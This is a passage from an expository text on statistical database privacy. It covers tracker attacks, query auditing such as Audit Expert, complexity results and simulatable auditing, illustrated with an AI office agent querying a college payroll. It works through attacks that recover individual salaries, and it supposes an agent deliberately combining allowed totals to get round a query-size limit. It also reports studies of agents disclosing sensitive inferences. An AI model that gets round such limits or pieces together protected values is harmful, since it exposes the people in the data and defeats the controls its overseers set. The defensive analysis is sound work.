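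The proof begins by grouping the records into $2k+1$ classes and choosing $4k$ records, with at least one from each class. With $k = 2$, eight records are chosen from five classes. The classes can contribute 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 records, or 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, or 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. In each case, one or more of the classes together contribute exactly four records. Denning and colleagues showed that for any $k$, one or more of the classes together contribute exactly $2k$. A condition that selects those classes covers $2k$ of the chosen records and at most the $n-4k$ records that were not chosen. It therefore covers between $2k$ and $n-2k$ records, as a general tracker must.

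A database with fewer classes may or may not have a general tracker. If eight records fall into classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, no condition covers exactly four of them, so the database has no general tracker for $k = 2$. But a statistical database is useful largely because its records differ in many ways, and these differences also make a tracker likely to exist.

A questioner who knows $m$ characteristics of the target has to try at most $2^m$ ways of dividing them to find an individual tracker. Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 records drawn at random from a medical database. With ten characteristics, the search takes at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ queries, which would be tedious for a person to enter but easy to automate.

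General trackers are usually easier to find. Schlorer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible query sets are general trackers, so a guess will usually succeed. Denning's textbook describes a search procedure that she and Schlorer devised in 1980. The procedure starts with one condition that covers too few records and another that covers the whole database. It then uses a binary search to pad the first and narrow the second until one of them covers between $2k$ and $n-2k$ records. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. In a test on a medical database, one or two queries were often enough.

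Later reviewers accepted these results. Adam and Wortmann reported a consensus that getting round a limit on query size is easy and takes few resources. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), a review of methods for protecting published statistics, still describes trackers as feasible for any group of target records with little computing. It adds that several users can defeat a limit on queries by sharing their answers. Agents that divide up a job and pool their results could do the same unintentionally.

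### What the attack assumes

The calculations assume that the tool gives exact answers. If it adds random noise or calculates each total from a random sample, subtracting two large totals no longer gives a precise salary.

They also assume that the data does not change between queries. If Grady got a raise after the first query, a later subtraction involving Grady's salary could give the wrong result. But changes can also create disclosures. Suppose the office agent reports the same department totals every month, and one person joins a department while nobody else's pay changes. The difference between the two months' totals is the newcomer's salary. Adam and Wortmann warn that frequent new versions of a database let snoopers exploit the differences in ways that are hard to predict. An agent that keeps its old reports has both versions.

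The questioner must also be free to choose the conditions. An agent that writes its own database queries usually has this freedom, but one whose tool accepts only a department name can get just the three department totals (51, 83 and 60), which do not determine anyone's salary. Denning and colleagues doubted that limiting only the form of conditions would help much, because a questioner can often rebuild a complex query from simple ones. If the tool did not allow "or", an agent could still find the total for employees who are men or in computer science by adding the men's total to the computer science total and subtracting the total for men in computer science, which gives $104 + 51 - 33 = 122$.

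Finally, linking a salary to a name requires outside knowledge. A general tracker needs no information about anyone in the database, but it only attaches a number to a description, and someone must still know whom the description fits. The office agent has the directory, and sex, department and position are enough to single out eight of the twelve employees. Cook and Knapp share a description, as do Baker and Hayes. If the tool accepted salary as a condition, the agent could still confirm that two people match Cook and Knapp's description and that two people with that description earn 25. This would reveal both women's salaries, although nothing distinguishes their records. For Baker and Hayes, the same method would show that one earns 15 and the other 18, but not which.

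### Trackers completed by accident

The arithmetic works regardless of the questioner's intentions. Suppose the office agent has to fill in a salary report that lists each department's total and, on the next line, the part that went to professors. For the statistics department, the two figures are 60 and 40. They cover three people and two people, so the tool allows both at $k = 2$. The difference, 20, is the salary of Jones, the only person who is not a professor. The agent has completed an individual tracker by filling in two ordinary lines of the report.

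Now suppose the dean also wants to compare men's and women's pay, so the report includes the men's total for each department. In statistics, that is 38. With $E$, $F$ and $J$ standing for the salaries of Engel, Flynn and Jones, the three lines are

$$E + F + J = 60, \qquad E + F = 40, \qquad E + J = 38$$

The only salaries that fit are 18 for Engel, 22 for Flynn and 20 for Jones. The report therefore discloses everyone's pay in the department, although each line covers at least two people. The same three lines don't determine anyone's salary in mathematics or computer science. Whether a report discloses an individual's salary thus depends on how its categories happen to divide the staff, which its author may not have checked.

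Denning and Schlorer rejected the idea of stopping trackers by refusing any query that shares too many records with an earlier one, because most statistical studies need heavily overlapping groups, such as all employees and all male employees. The budget report needs them too. An individual tracker needs only a group and part of that group, so a rule strict enough to block the tracker would also block much of the report.

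An agent might also get round the limit on purpose to finish a report, without wanting to know anyone's salary. At $k = 4$, the tool withholds the statistics total because it covers only three people. The agent could request the totals for men, women, computer science and mathematics, which are all allowed, and calculate the statistics total as $104 + 90 - 51 - 83 = 60$. Such a workaround is plausible given how Jha and colleagues' agents reacted to a missing file, though those experiments did not involve statistical queries.

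Tracker theorems show that a questioner who is trying to learn a protected value can nearly always do so. That is the right standard for a snooper, who will keep searching for a tracker until they find one. The theorems do not give the probability that an agent with a different aim will disclose something by accident.

Schlorer's figure of 99% is easy to misread because a general tracker reveals nothing by itself. The men at the college are a general tracker, and their total salary is harmless. The attack also needs a query such as "men, or female computer science professors", which few budget reports would contain. Accidental disclosure is more likely to come from a total and a subtotal that differ by one person. How often that happens depends on how large the groups are, how many ways the report breaks them down, and how many reports the agent produces from the same data.

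### Evidence on how often it happens

In the database literature, Denning and Schlorer collected figures on how often a table isolates one person. Across 27 databases, when a table averaged 17 records per cell, about 1% of its cells contained exactly one record. If people were spread evenly and their characteristics were unrelated, the figure would be less than one in a million, so isolated people are far more common than the average group size suggests. A questioner learns an isolated person's salary only if the tool answers the queries whose difference isolates that person. Denning and Schlorer did not count how often ordinary users ask such queries, so the 1% is not a rate of accidental disclosure.

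The Census Bureau's list of Illinois doctors was probably an accidental disclosure, but one case cannot establish a rate.

Some recent research on language models concerns deliberate attacks, in which someone sets out to learn a protected fact. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), which covers databases queried through a language model, lists subtracting aggregate statistics as a type of attack. In another of its examples, a user compares two sets of results that differ by one student and learns whether that student has a disability. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) spreads a private fact across several agents so that none of them can reveal it alone, then tests whether an adversary can reconstruct it from their answers.

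*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* comes closer to the accidental case. It reports tests of six models on 1,000 invented tasks with no attacker. In an illustrative example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for another job and says so in the report.

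In each test case, the task required between two and five tool results, and each result also contained one piece of the evidence for a sensitive conclusion. An agent that collected only the required results would therefore still have all the evidence. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

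The researchers also ran four of the models with reasoning switched on and checked both the reasoning and the final answer. The conclusion appeared in the reasoning, the answer or both in 3,697 of 4,000 runs. In 440 of those runs, the agent made the inference in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. The agents in these runs usually deduced what they could, which is evidence against assuming that agents rarely put together what they have collected.

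However, the researchers started each case from a sensitive conclusion and worked backwards, so the evidence was always present. The 88.6% measures how often an agent disclosed a conclusion when the task supplied everything needed to reach it. They state that their results do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. Such an estimate would also require the share of ordinary tasks that supply this evidence. The conclusions in the test were also matters of interpretation, such as whether someone is job-hunting. A model that readily infers these may not subtract one salary total from another.

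None of these studies measures how often a routine set of queries completes a tracker, and such measurements are hard to find elsewhere. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, no benchmark yet evaluates an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. A narrower study would be enough for statistical queries. It would require a log of the queries agents send during ordinary work, access to the underlying records, and a way to test which individual values the answers determine.

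## What it costs to check what the answers reveal

To catch an accidental disclosure, an auditor has to work out which individual values a set of answers determines. Researchers call this the auditing problem. A value is disclosed if it is the same in every database that fits the queries and their true answers. For example, the answers disclose Jones's salary if it is 20 in every such database, but not if it differs between two of them, even if the queries look suspicious.

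Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* distinguish offline auditing, which searches a log for disclosures that have already happened, from online auditing, which checks each query before the user gets an answer. Both need the same basic calculation. For totals of ordinary numbers it is routine algebra, but for yes-or-no data no known method is fast in every case.

### Totals of ordinary numbers

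Suppose the protected values are real numbers with no known upper or lower limit. A query for a total can then be written as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each record it covers. The three lines of the dean's report on the statistics department look like this.

| Query | Engel | Flynn | Jones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Professors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
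| Men | 1 | 0 | 1 | 38 |

Let $A$ be the grid of ones and zeros and $b$ the column of answers. A database $x$ fits the answers when $Ax = b$. Let $e_i$ be the row with a one for record $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The answers determine $x_i$ if and only if $e_i$ lies in the row space of $A$, meaning you can build $e_i$ by adding, subtracting and scaling the rows of $A$.

One half of this follows directly, because if some combination of the rows gives $e_i$, the same combination of the answers gives $x_i$. For example, the first row minus the second is $(0, 0, 1)$, so Jones earns $60 - 40 = 20$.

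For the other half, suppose that no combination gives $e_i$. Linear algebra then guarantees a set of changes $z$ that alters $x_i$ but leaves every answer as it was:

$$Az = 0, \qquad z_i \neq 0$$

If $x$ fits the answers, so does $x + tz$ for any number $t$, so $x_i$ could be any number. For example, if the agent has only the professors' total and the men's total, raising Engel's salary by any amount and lowering Flynn's and Jones's by the same amount changes neither total. With unbounded real numbers, a set of totals either fixes a value or leaves that value, considered alone, completely unrestricted.

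The combination that fixes a value can be hard to spot. *Secure Databases* gives the example of nine political contributors, grouped by industry, party, region and the favouritism the administration showed them. The database releases twelve totals, each covering three contributors, and together they determine what every contributor gave. One formula for the first contributor, in thousands of dollars, is

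$$C_1 = \tfrac{1}{9}\bigl(\text{steel} + \text{independents} + 2\,\text{Democrats} + 3\,\text{West} + 6\,\text{Northeast} - 4\,\text{sugar} - 4\,\text{medium} - 2\,\text{low}\bigr)$$

where "medium" and "low" are levels of favouritism. The result is 60. Few people would find this by looking at the totals, but a computer finds it by solving the equations.

### Audit Expert

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, turned the row-space test into a practical method known as Audit Expert. It stores only linearly independent rows, so a database of $n$ records never requires more than $n$ of them, whereas storing every query would take more and more space. If a new query is a linear combination of stored rows, the user could already have calculated its answer, so the auditor can give the answer and store nothing.

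Otherwise, the auditor provisionally adds the new row and simplifies the matrix by elementary row operations, as in solving simultaneous equations. In the simplified matrix, each row has a leading column, where it has a one and every other row has a zero. A value is fixed exactly when some row has a single nonzero entry. A combination of two or more rows cannot equal $e_i$, because it has nonzero entries in at least two leading columns.

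Suppose the office agent asks for the statistics department's total first. The matrix contains one row, $(1, 1, 1)$. If the agent then asks for the professors' total, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row would reveal Jones's salary, so the auditor refuses. It also refuses the men's total, which would reveal Flynn's, and the dean gets one line of the three. But suppose the agent asks for the professors first and the men second. The matrix is then

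$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

No row has a single nonzero entry, so the auditor answers both queries and refuses only the department total. The dean gets two lines.

An auditor that decides query by query can release less than it safely could. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that releasing as much as possible without a compromise is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every large case. The difficulty is in choosing the best set of totals to release, since checking a given set is easy.

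Audit Expert takes at most on the order of $n^2$ steps to process a new query. Adam and Wortmann considered its processing time and storage excessive and concluded that it suited only small databases. That judgement is now dated. For a payroll of 10,000 people, $n^2$ is 100 million steps, which an ordinary computer can now run in about a second. Processing a query also takes that many steps only when the matrix is nearly full. With $r$ stored rows, an update takes roughly $2rn$ steps, so if an agent had already sent 50 queries to the same payroll, checking the next one would take about a million.

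Checking takes even less work if an administrator chooses the permitted queries in advance. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* (1996), Audit Expert in this static mode can handle large databases and achieve maximum usability, though the best set of queries may leave out one that somebody badly needs. If users can also pose a limited number of their own queries, choosing the best set becomes NP-complete again, except in some restricted cases. The static mode could work for an office that produces the same budget report every month, but it is much less suited to an agent that makes up its queries as it goes.

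Auditing totals over ranges takes less computation than auditing totals over arbitrary sets of records. Suppose the records are in order of age and each query asks for the total salary between two ages. Let $S_j$ be the total of the first $j$ salaries. A query for records $i$ to $j$ gives $S_j - S_{i-1}$, which we can draw as a link between the points $i-1$ and $j$. The salary $x_i$ is $S_i - S_{i-1}$, so the answers reveal it if and only if a chain of links connects $i-1$ to $i$. For example, the total for records 1 to 5 links 0 to 5, the total for 3 to 5 links 2 to 5, and the total for 1 to 3 links 0 to 3. Together they reveal the third salary, because the chain from 2 to 5 to 0 to 3 connects 2 to 3. Adam and Wortmann report that Chin and colleagues used the structure of range queries in 1984 to cut the time to check a new query to the order of $n$, as long as there are fewer than $n$ queries.

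Auditing the office agent would also take more information than its own query log contains. Audit Expert keeps a separate record for each user, so it would miss agents that pool their results unless it treated them as one user. An administrator can add a user's outside knowledge to the record as extra rows. If Irons is the user, for example, her own salary is a row with a single 1. Adam and Wortmann note that in practice users rarely know exactly who is in each query set, but the office agent could use the staff directory to work this out.

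In 1983, McLeish proposed a different kind of auditing, which looks for suspicious query patterns. Each query specifies some characteristics and leaves others open, and McLeish calculated the share of open characteristics at which the risk of compromise is greatest. The auditor flags users whose queries come statistically close to that share. Adam and Wortmann describe the work as preliminary. Even if it worked well against snoopers, it would probably miss the disclosure of three salaries in the dean's report, because the report uses only three ordinary queries, far too few to form a statistical pattern.

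### Limiting how much queries overlap

A simpler rule, which Denning and Schlorer rejected as too restrictive, refuses any query that shares too many records with an earlier one. *Secure Databases* works out how much protection this gives. Suppose every query covers exactly $k$ records, no two queries share more than $r$, and the user already knows $l$ of the values. To learn another, the user needs at least

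$$1 + \frac{k-(l+1)}{r}$$

queries. The proof counts how often records appear. An unknown value other than the target has to appear in at least two queries, or there would be nothing to cancel it. The first query brings in $k$ records. At most $l+1$ of them, the known values and the target, can do without a second appearance, and each later query can repeat at most $r$ of the rest.

If queries cover 100 records and may share 20, the formula gives a minimum of six queries. Adam and Wortmann point out that for typical limits this minimum doesn't hinder an attacker in practice. An attack may need more queries than the minimum, but *Secure Databases* also contains attacks that come fairly close to it. With $r = 1$ and no prior knowledge, the minimum is $k$ queries and a known attack takes $2k-1$.

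That attack works at the college with $k = 3$. To find Dodd's salary, the questioner arranges six other employees in a grid.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Adams | Engel | Flynn | 60 |
| Row 2 | Grady | Irons | Jones | 33 |
| Column total with Dodd added | 45 | 36 | 57 | |

The two row queries and the three column queries each cover three people, and no two queries share more than one person. The columns add up to 138 and the rows to 93. The difference, 45, is three times Dodd's salary, so Dodd earns 15.

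A strict enough version of the rule stops this. With $k = 5$ and $r = 1$, the counting argument shows that a user who starts out knowing no salaries cannot compromise a database of fewer than 15 records, so the college's twelve employees are safe. But the tool then becomes almost useless, because it can never answer more than four queries in total. Two queries that include the same person can have nobody else in common, and each needs four of that person's eleven colleagues, so no one can be in more than two queries. The twelve employees can therefore fill at most 24 places, and each query takes five.

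Audit Expert avoids much of this waste because it checks what the answers reveal together instead of how much the queries overlap. Large overlaps are often harmless, and small ones can add up to a disclosure, as they do in the grid.

### Yes-or-no data

Now suppose the tool counts how many employees in a group have taken medical leave. Each protected value is 1 for yes or 0 for no. For four employees, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, the tool gives three counts:

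$$x + y + w = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1$$

Over the real numbers, these equations have infinitely many solutions, since any $z$ works with $x = y = 1-z$ and $w = 2z-1$. No value is fixed, so Audit Expert would allow all three answers. But $z$ can only be 0 or 1. If it were 0, $x$ and $y$ would both be 1, and the first count would be at least two. So $z$ is 1, $x$ and $y$ are 0, and $w$ is 1, which means the three counts reveal everyone's medical leave.

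The answers matter here as well as the queries. If a query counts how many of two employees took leave, a count of two reveals that both did, while a count of one doesn't reveal which. Shmatikov concludes that an auditor of yes-or-no data has to consider the actual values. Its refusals then depend on those values, so they can reveal information too.

Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved in 2003 that auditing counts of yes-or-no data is coNP-complete. A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose every query covers one particular employee, $u$, and three others, and every answer is 1:

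$$u + a + b + c = 1, \qquad u + a + d + f = 1, \qquad \dots$$

The answers always fit a database in which only $u$ took leave. They also fit one in which $u$ did not take leave exactly when some of the other employees can be picked so that each query contains exactly one of them. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a version of the satisfiability problem and is NP-complete. A solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The answers fix the value of $u$ exactly when no such choice exists, so deciding whether they fix it is coNP-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" answer has a proof that is easy to check. A method that solved any coNP-complete problem quickly in every case would show that P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

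With four other employees, the puzzle can still be solved by hand. Suppose there are four queries, each covering $u$ and a different three of the four, and each returns a count of 1. If $u$ did not take leave, each query must contain exactly one person who did, for a total of four appearances. But each of the four employees appears in three queries, so the total must be a multiple of three. Four is not, so $u$ took leave. The row-space test would again miss this, because it allows real values, and the answers also fit if $u$ is 0 and the others are one third each.

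### Which queries are hard to audit

Many other combinations of data and query fall between easy totals and hard counts. In the table, "hard" means that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

| Protected values | Permitted queries | Auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded real numbers | Totals | Fast |
| Real numbers | Maxima | Fast |
| Real numbers | Totals and maxima | Hard |
| Yes or no | Counts over one-dimensional ranges | Fast |
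| Yes or no | Counts over two-dimensional ranges | Hard |
| Yes or no | Counts over any group | Hard |
| Any finite set of numbers | Maxima only, or minima only | Fast |
| Yes or no | Maxima and minima | Hard |

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan found an efficient method for auditing queries on yes-or-no data when each query covers a one-dimensional range, such as everyone between two ages. They proved that auditing the same kind of data is NP-hard for two-dimensional ranges, such as everyone between two ages and two pay grades.

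*Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, explains why the one-dimensional case is easy. If the records are in order, the 1s in each query's row are consecutive. If values need not be whole numbers, the solutions within the permitted limits form a many-sided solid, and when the 1s are consecutive, every corner of that solid has whole-number coordinates. The smallest and largest possible values of each unknown occur at corners, so the real-number calculation also gives the right answer for whole numbers. In the medical leave example, the rows cannot all be put in consecutive form, and the real solutions give different ranges from the yes-or-no solutions.

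Maxima are easy to check for a different reason. Each answer puts a ceiling on everyone in the group, and at least one person has to reach it. Shmatikov describes a test from Kleinberg and colleagues that finds each person's lowest ceiling among the queries that include them. If only one person in a query has that query's answer as their lowest ceiling, that person must have the maximum, because everyone else in the group has less. Suppose the office agent learns that the highest salary in statistics is 22 and the highest among the men there is 20. The men's lowest ceiling is 20, so only Flynn can earn 22. The agent can't determine either man's salary, because either could be the one who earns 20.

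Totals and maxima are each easy to audit on real numbers, but Francis Chin proved in 1986 that auditing a mixture of them is NP-hard. For example, a questioner might learn that the two men in the mathematics department, Baker and Hayes, earn 33 in total and that the higher salary is 18. One must then earn 18 and the other 15, so each salary has only two possible values. By repeating this with other pairs, the questioner can turn real-number data into yes-or-no data, and auditing further totals then becomes the same hard problem as auditing counts.

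This matters for agents that write their own database queries, because they can usually request a count, an average, a maximum or a sorted list whenever convenient. A separate fast auditor for each type of query would miss what the answers reveal when combined.

Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, looked for a general rule that separates the easy cases from the hard ones when the protected values come from a finite set. They used constraint satisfaction problems, in which the task is to decide whether a list of unknowns can be given values that meet every constraint. Sudoku is a familiar example. The answer to a query is a constraint because it limits which combinations of values the covered records can have.

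To audit a value $v$, one can add the constraint $v = d$ for each possibility $d$ and check whether the whole set of constraints can still be satisfied. The possibilities that pass are exactly those the answers leave open. If a computer can do each of these checks quickly, auditing is quick. Jonsson and Krokhin proved the converse, that auditing is quick only if every one of these constraint problems is, for the general problem of deciding whether the answers narrow a value to at most a given number of possibilities.

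Under the classification, auditing is coNP-complete in all the remaining cases, but in 2008 this half of the result depended on the dichotomy conjecture. The conjecture is that every constraint satisfaction problem with a fixed finite set of constraint types is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Mathematicians had then proved it only for unknowns with up to three possible values. In 2017 Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved it for any finite number of values. For finite sets of query types, the classification therefore no longer depends on the conjecture. Like all these hardness results, it still assumes that P and NP differ.

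Counts of yes-or-no data are hard to audit, but if the tool reports only whether each count is odd or even, auditing is fast, because a form of row reduction works in arithmetic modulo 2. The geometric mean is easy to audit if the two possible values are 0 and 1, because a mean of 0 shows only that somebody has a 0. It is hard to audit if the values are 1 and 2, because the mean then reveals exactly how many people have a 2.

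Jonsson and Krokhin also list medians as hard, but their example, medians of three yes-or-no values, is easy. Such a median means only that at least two of the values are yes, or that at least two are no. Either can be written as conditions on pairs of yes-or-no values, which are quick to solve. Their conclusion does hold for medians of five, which are hard by their own criteria.

### Answers that only narrow a value down

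All the tests so far check for exact disclosure. Suppose the college's published pay scale runs from 3 to 25. The office agent asks for the total salary of the two women in mathematics, and the answer is 50. Both must earn 25, the top of the scale. Audit Expert represents the query as one row with two ones and allows it because it does not account for the scale's limits.

More often, limits narrow a value to a range. In an example from Li and colleagues, products A and C together have sales of 200, and products A and B have sales of 4,200. Sales cannot be negative, so A's sales are between 0 and 200, and B's are between 4,000 and 4,200. The width of B's range is at most 5% of B's sales, which the company may consider equivalent to disclosing the figure.

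For a single total $b$, if each value $x_i$ has a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $r_i$, then every value in the query satisfies

$$\max\Bigl(l_k,\; b - \sum_{i \neq k} r_i\Bigr) \;\le\; x_k \;\le\; \min\Bigl(r_k,\; b - \sum_{i \neq k} l_i\Bigr)$$

The sums run over the other records in the query. For the two mathematicians, both sides come to 25. With several overlapping totals, the auditor has to find the smallest and largest $x_k$ that fit all the answers and limits. If the values are real numbers, this is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The auditor does two such calculations for every record and refuses the query if any range becomes narrower than the administrator allows.

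Li and colleagues estimate that auditing $m$ queries takes on the order of $mn^{5.5}$ steps with one of the best algorithms available to them, compared with $mn^2$ for Audit Expert. For whole numbers, the problem is NP-hard except for one-dimensional ranges. In *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, Lu, Li and colleagues reduced the work by keeping the current range for each value and adjusting it when a new query arrives, instead of solving the problem again from the whole log. They describe this as the first practical solution for auditing ranges online.

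Checking whether answers narrow a value to a small range can be harder than checking whether they reveal it exactly, even when the data is finite. Jonsson and Krokhin constructed query types for which an auditor can quickly tell whether a value has only one possibility left, but deciding whether it has at most two is coNP-complete.

Protecting against partial compromise therefore takes more work per check, and the administrator also has to decide what range of possible values is too narrow. For the office agent, the pay scale example suggests that some of this extra work is worthwhile. Salary bands, ages and performance ratings all have published limits, which an agent is likely to come across when it reads an office's documents.

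### Working around the worst case

Hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no method can be both exact and fast on every query, assuming that P and NP differ, but they don't show whether the queries that people and agents actually send are hard. Li and colleagues make this point about their own result, noting that branch-and-bound, cutting planes and other established techniques solve many whole-number problems in practice. Branch-and-bound splits the possibilities into groups and discards a group once it is clear that no solution can be in it.

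The auditor also starts with an advantage, because it already has the true database, which always fits the answers. If a second database also fits the answers but has a different value for some entry, the answers don't fix that value, and anyone can check this by adding up the totals. To clear a yes-or-no value, the auditor only has to find a database that fits the answers with that value reversed. One such database may clear many values. If Engel took medical leave and Jones did not, and every query covers both of them or neither, exchanging their values changes no answer and clears both.

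A program that searches for such alternatives may find one, which shows that the value is safe, or prove that none exists, which shows that the value is disclosed. If it runs out of time first, the auditor can refuse the query. An auditor that does so never gives answers that determine a protected value, even on the hardest cases, but it will sometimes refuse a harmless query because it could not prove in time that the query was harmless.

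The auditor also often has fewer unknowns to solve for than there are records. If two employees meet exactly the same permitted conditions, swapping their values changes no answer, so a count depends only on how many people in each class of matching employees have a yes. A university that records two sexes, 30 departments and five positions has at most 300 classes, whether it employs 1,000 people or 100,000, so the auditor solves for at most 300 numbers. The answers reveal a person's value only if they imply that everyone in that person's class has a yes or that everyone has a no. When there are only a few queries, even fewer classes matter. Three queries divide the staff into at most eight groups, according to which of the three cover each person, so a three-line report is easy to audit however large the payroll. Hard cases require many queries that overlap in many different ways.

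Such cases may be rare in an agent's ordinary work, though that is a guess about how agents query databases. But an agent that explores a table by trying one breakdown after another could unintentionally build up a tangled set of overlapping queries.

If even a time-limited search is too slow, an auditor can use a quick test that errs towards refusal. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proposed one based on exchanging two people's values. In Shmatikov's description, the auditor lists which queries cover each person. If everyone with a yes is in exactly the same queries as someone with a no, and vice versa, the answers don't determine anyone's value. Otherwise the auditor refuses to answer.

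This test never approves a count that discloses someone's value, but it can refuse many that are safe. Suppose exactly one of Engel and Flynn took medical leave, and exactly one of Flynn and Jones did. Either Flynn took leave and Engel and Jones did not, or Engel and Jones did and Flynn did not, so the two counts don't reveal whether any of the three took leave. Engel is only in the first query, Jones is only in the second, and Flynn is in both, so nobody has a counterpart and the auditor still refuses the second count.

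In *Cardinality-Based Inference Control in Sum-Only Data Cubes*, Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia took a similar approach to data cubes, which are tables of totals at several levels of detail, such as by department, by month and by both. They derived conditions that guarantee that no individual value can be deduced from the totals. A cube that fails the conditions may still be safe, but an auditor that relies on them has to treat it as unsafe.

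## Why a refusal can give the secret away

An auditor that withholds every dangerous answer can still disclose a protected value, because the questioner can work out why it refused. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) gives an example with three real numbers. The questioner asks for their total and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. The largest cannot be below 5, or the total would be less than 15. If it were above 5, revealing it would not have determined any of the three numbers, so the auditor would have answered. The questioner can therefore conclude that all three numbers are 5.

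Answering would have revealed the same thing, so by the second query the auditor had no safe reply. Earlier researchers had overlooked this problem, and Kenthapadi (2006) notes that an attacker could use some of their auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

### How much refusals can reveal

Refusals can leak information even when every query is of the same kind. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) gives an example in which a questioner learns that the largest of four numbers is 10, then asks for the largest of the first three and is refused. The questioner can infer that the fourth number is 10, because only then would an answer have revealed the exact value of any of the numbers.

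Kenthapadi and colleagues built an attack on a whole database from this idea. Suppose all the values are different. The attacker divides the records into groups of four and asks for the maximum of each group, which the auditor always gives. The attacker then drops one record at random and asks for the maximum of the other three. With probability 1/4 the dropped record holds the maximum, and the auditor's refusal reveals its value. If the auditor answers, the attacker drops a second record and asks about the last two. The chance of success in each group is

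$$\frac14 + \frac34 \cdot \frac13 = \frac12$$

There are $n/4$ groups, so the attacker learns $n/8$ values on average. For a payroll of 10,000 people, that is 1,250 exact salaries from at most 7,500 queries.

Yes-or-no data is even more vulnerable. Suppose Adams, Baker and Flynn took medical leave and Cook, Dodd and Engel did not. An attacker asks how many people took leave in each pair of adjacent names on the staff list. The auditor answers when the count is 1 and refuses when it is 0 or 2, because either of those counts would reveal both people's values.

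| Pair | True count | Reply | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Baker | 2 | Refusal | They match |
| Baker and Cook | 1 | 1 | They differ |
| Cook and Dodd | 0 | Refusal | They match |
| Dodd and Engel | 0 | Refusal | They match |
| Engel and Flynn | 1 | 1 | They differ |

Only two databases fit these replies, the true one and its exact opposite. With $n$ people, an attacker needs $n-1$ queries to narrow the possibilities to these two. One more query can often identify the true one. If the attacker asks about Adams, Baker and Dodd together, the count is 2. An auditor that ignores its own refusals gives that answer, because a count of two out of three doesn't by itself reveal anyone's value. But the attacker already knows that Adams and Baker match and that Dodd differs from them, so the answer reveals all six values.

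Limits on numerical values cause similar leaks. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor counts a value as disclosed once the questioner can place it within a range one unit wide. The auditor refuses to give the total of the first two values, which it does only if both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then gives the total of the second and third, which is 50. The second value therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two are each at most 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

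### Refusals the questioner could have predicted

To prevent these leaks, Kenthapadi and colleagues require an auditor to decide whether to answer without using anything the questioner doesn't have. An auditor is simulatable if its decision on query $q_t$ depends only on

$$q_1, \dots, q_t \quad\text{and}\quad a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$$

where the $q$s are the queries and the $a$s are the earlier replies. The decision may also depend on general knowledge about how the data is distributed, but not on the true answer $a_t$ or any other protected value. Shmatikov explains the name by imagining a simulator, a program that has the queries and past answers but not the database. If such a program can reproduce the auditor's decisions, the decisions can't contain information about the database that the questioner lacks.

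This also simplifies the auditor's records. The questioner could have predicted each refusal, so a refusal doesn't rule out any possible database, and the auditor can ignore it when checking later queries.

Audit Expert, the method for totals of unbounded numbers, is already simulatable because it depends only on which records each query covers. The exchange test for yes-or-no data is not simulatable, because it depends on whose value is yes, and neither is the time-limited search that starts from the true database.

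The rule on query size is simulatable only if the questioner knows how many people each condition covers. The staff directory gives that number for conditions on sex, department and position. But suppose the payroll tool also accepted conditions on salary and refused queries that cover fewer than two people. An agent could then ask for a count of employees who are either female computer science professors or statistics administrators earning 10. Dodd always matches and Jones matches only if he earns 10, so a refusal reveals that Jones doesn't earn 10.

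For maxima, Kenthapadi and colleagues gave an algorithm that tests possible answers in place of the true one. There are infinitely many possible answers, but only their order relative to earlier answers matters. If $\ell$ earlier queries overlap with the new one and have different answers $a_1 < \dots < a_\ell$, the auditor tests

$$a_1 - 1,\quad a_1,\quad \frac{a_1+a_2}{2},\quad a_2,\quad \dots,\quad a_\ell,\quad a_\ell + 1$$

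These $2\ell+1$ numbers are the earlier answers, one number from each gap between neighbouring answers, and one number beyond each end. For each candidate, the auditor checks whether some database fits both the candidate and the earlier answers. If so, it uses the test of lowest ceilings from Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan to check whether the candidate would determine anyone's value. The auditor refuses if any candidate passes the first check and would determine a value.

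Suppose the office agent learns that the highest salary in the statistics department is 22, then asks for the highest among the men there.

| Candidate | Possible? | Would it fix a salary? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Yes | Yes, because only Flynn could then earn 22 |
| 22 | Yes | No |
| 23 | No, because the men belong to the department | |

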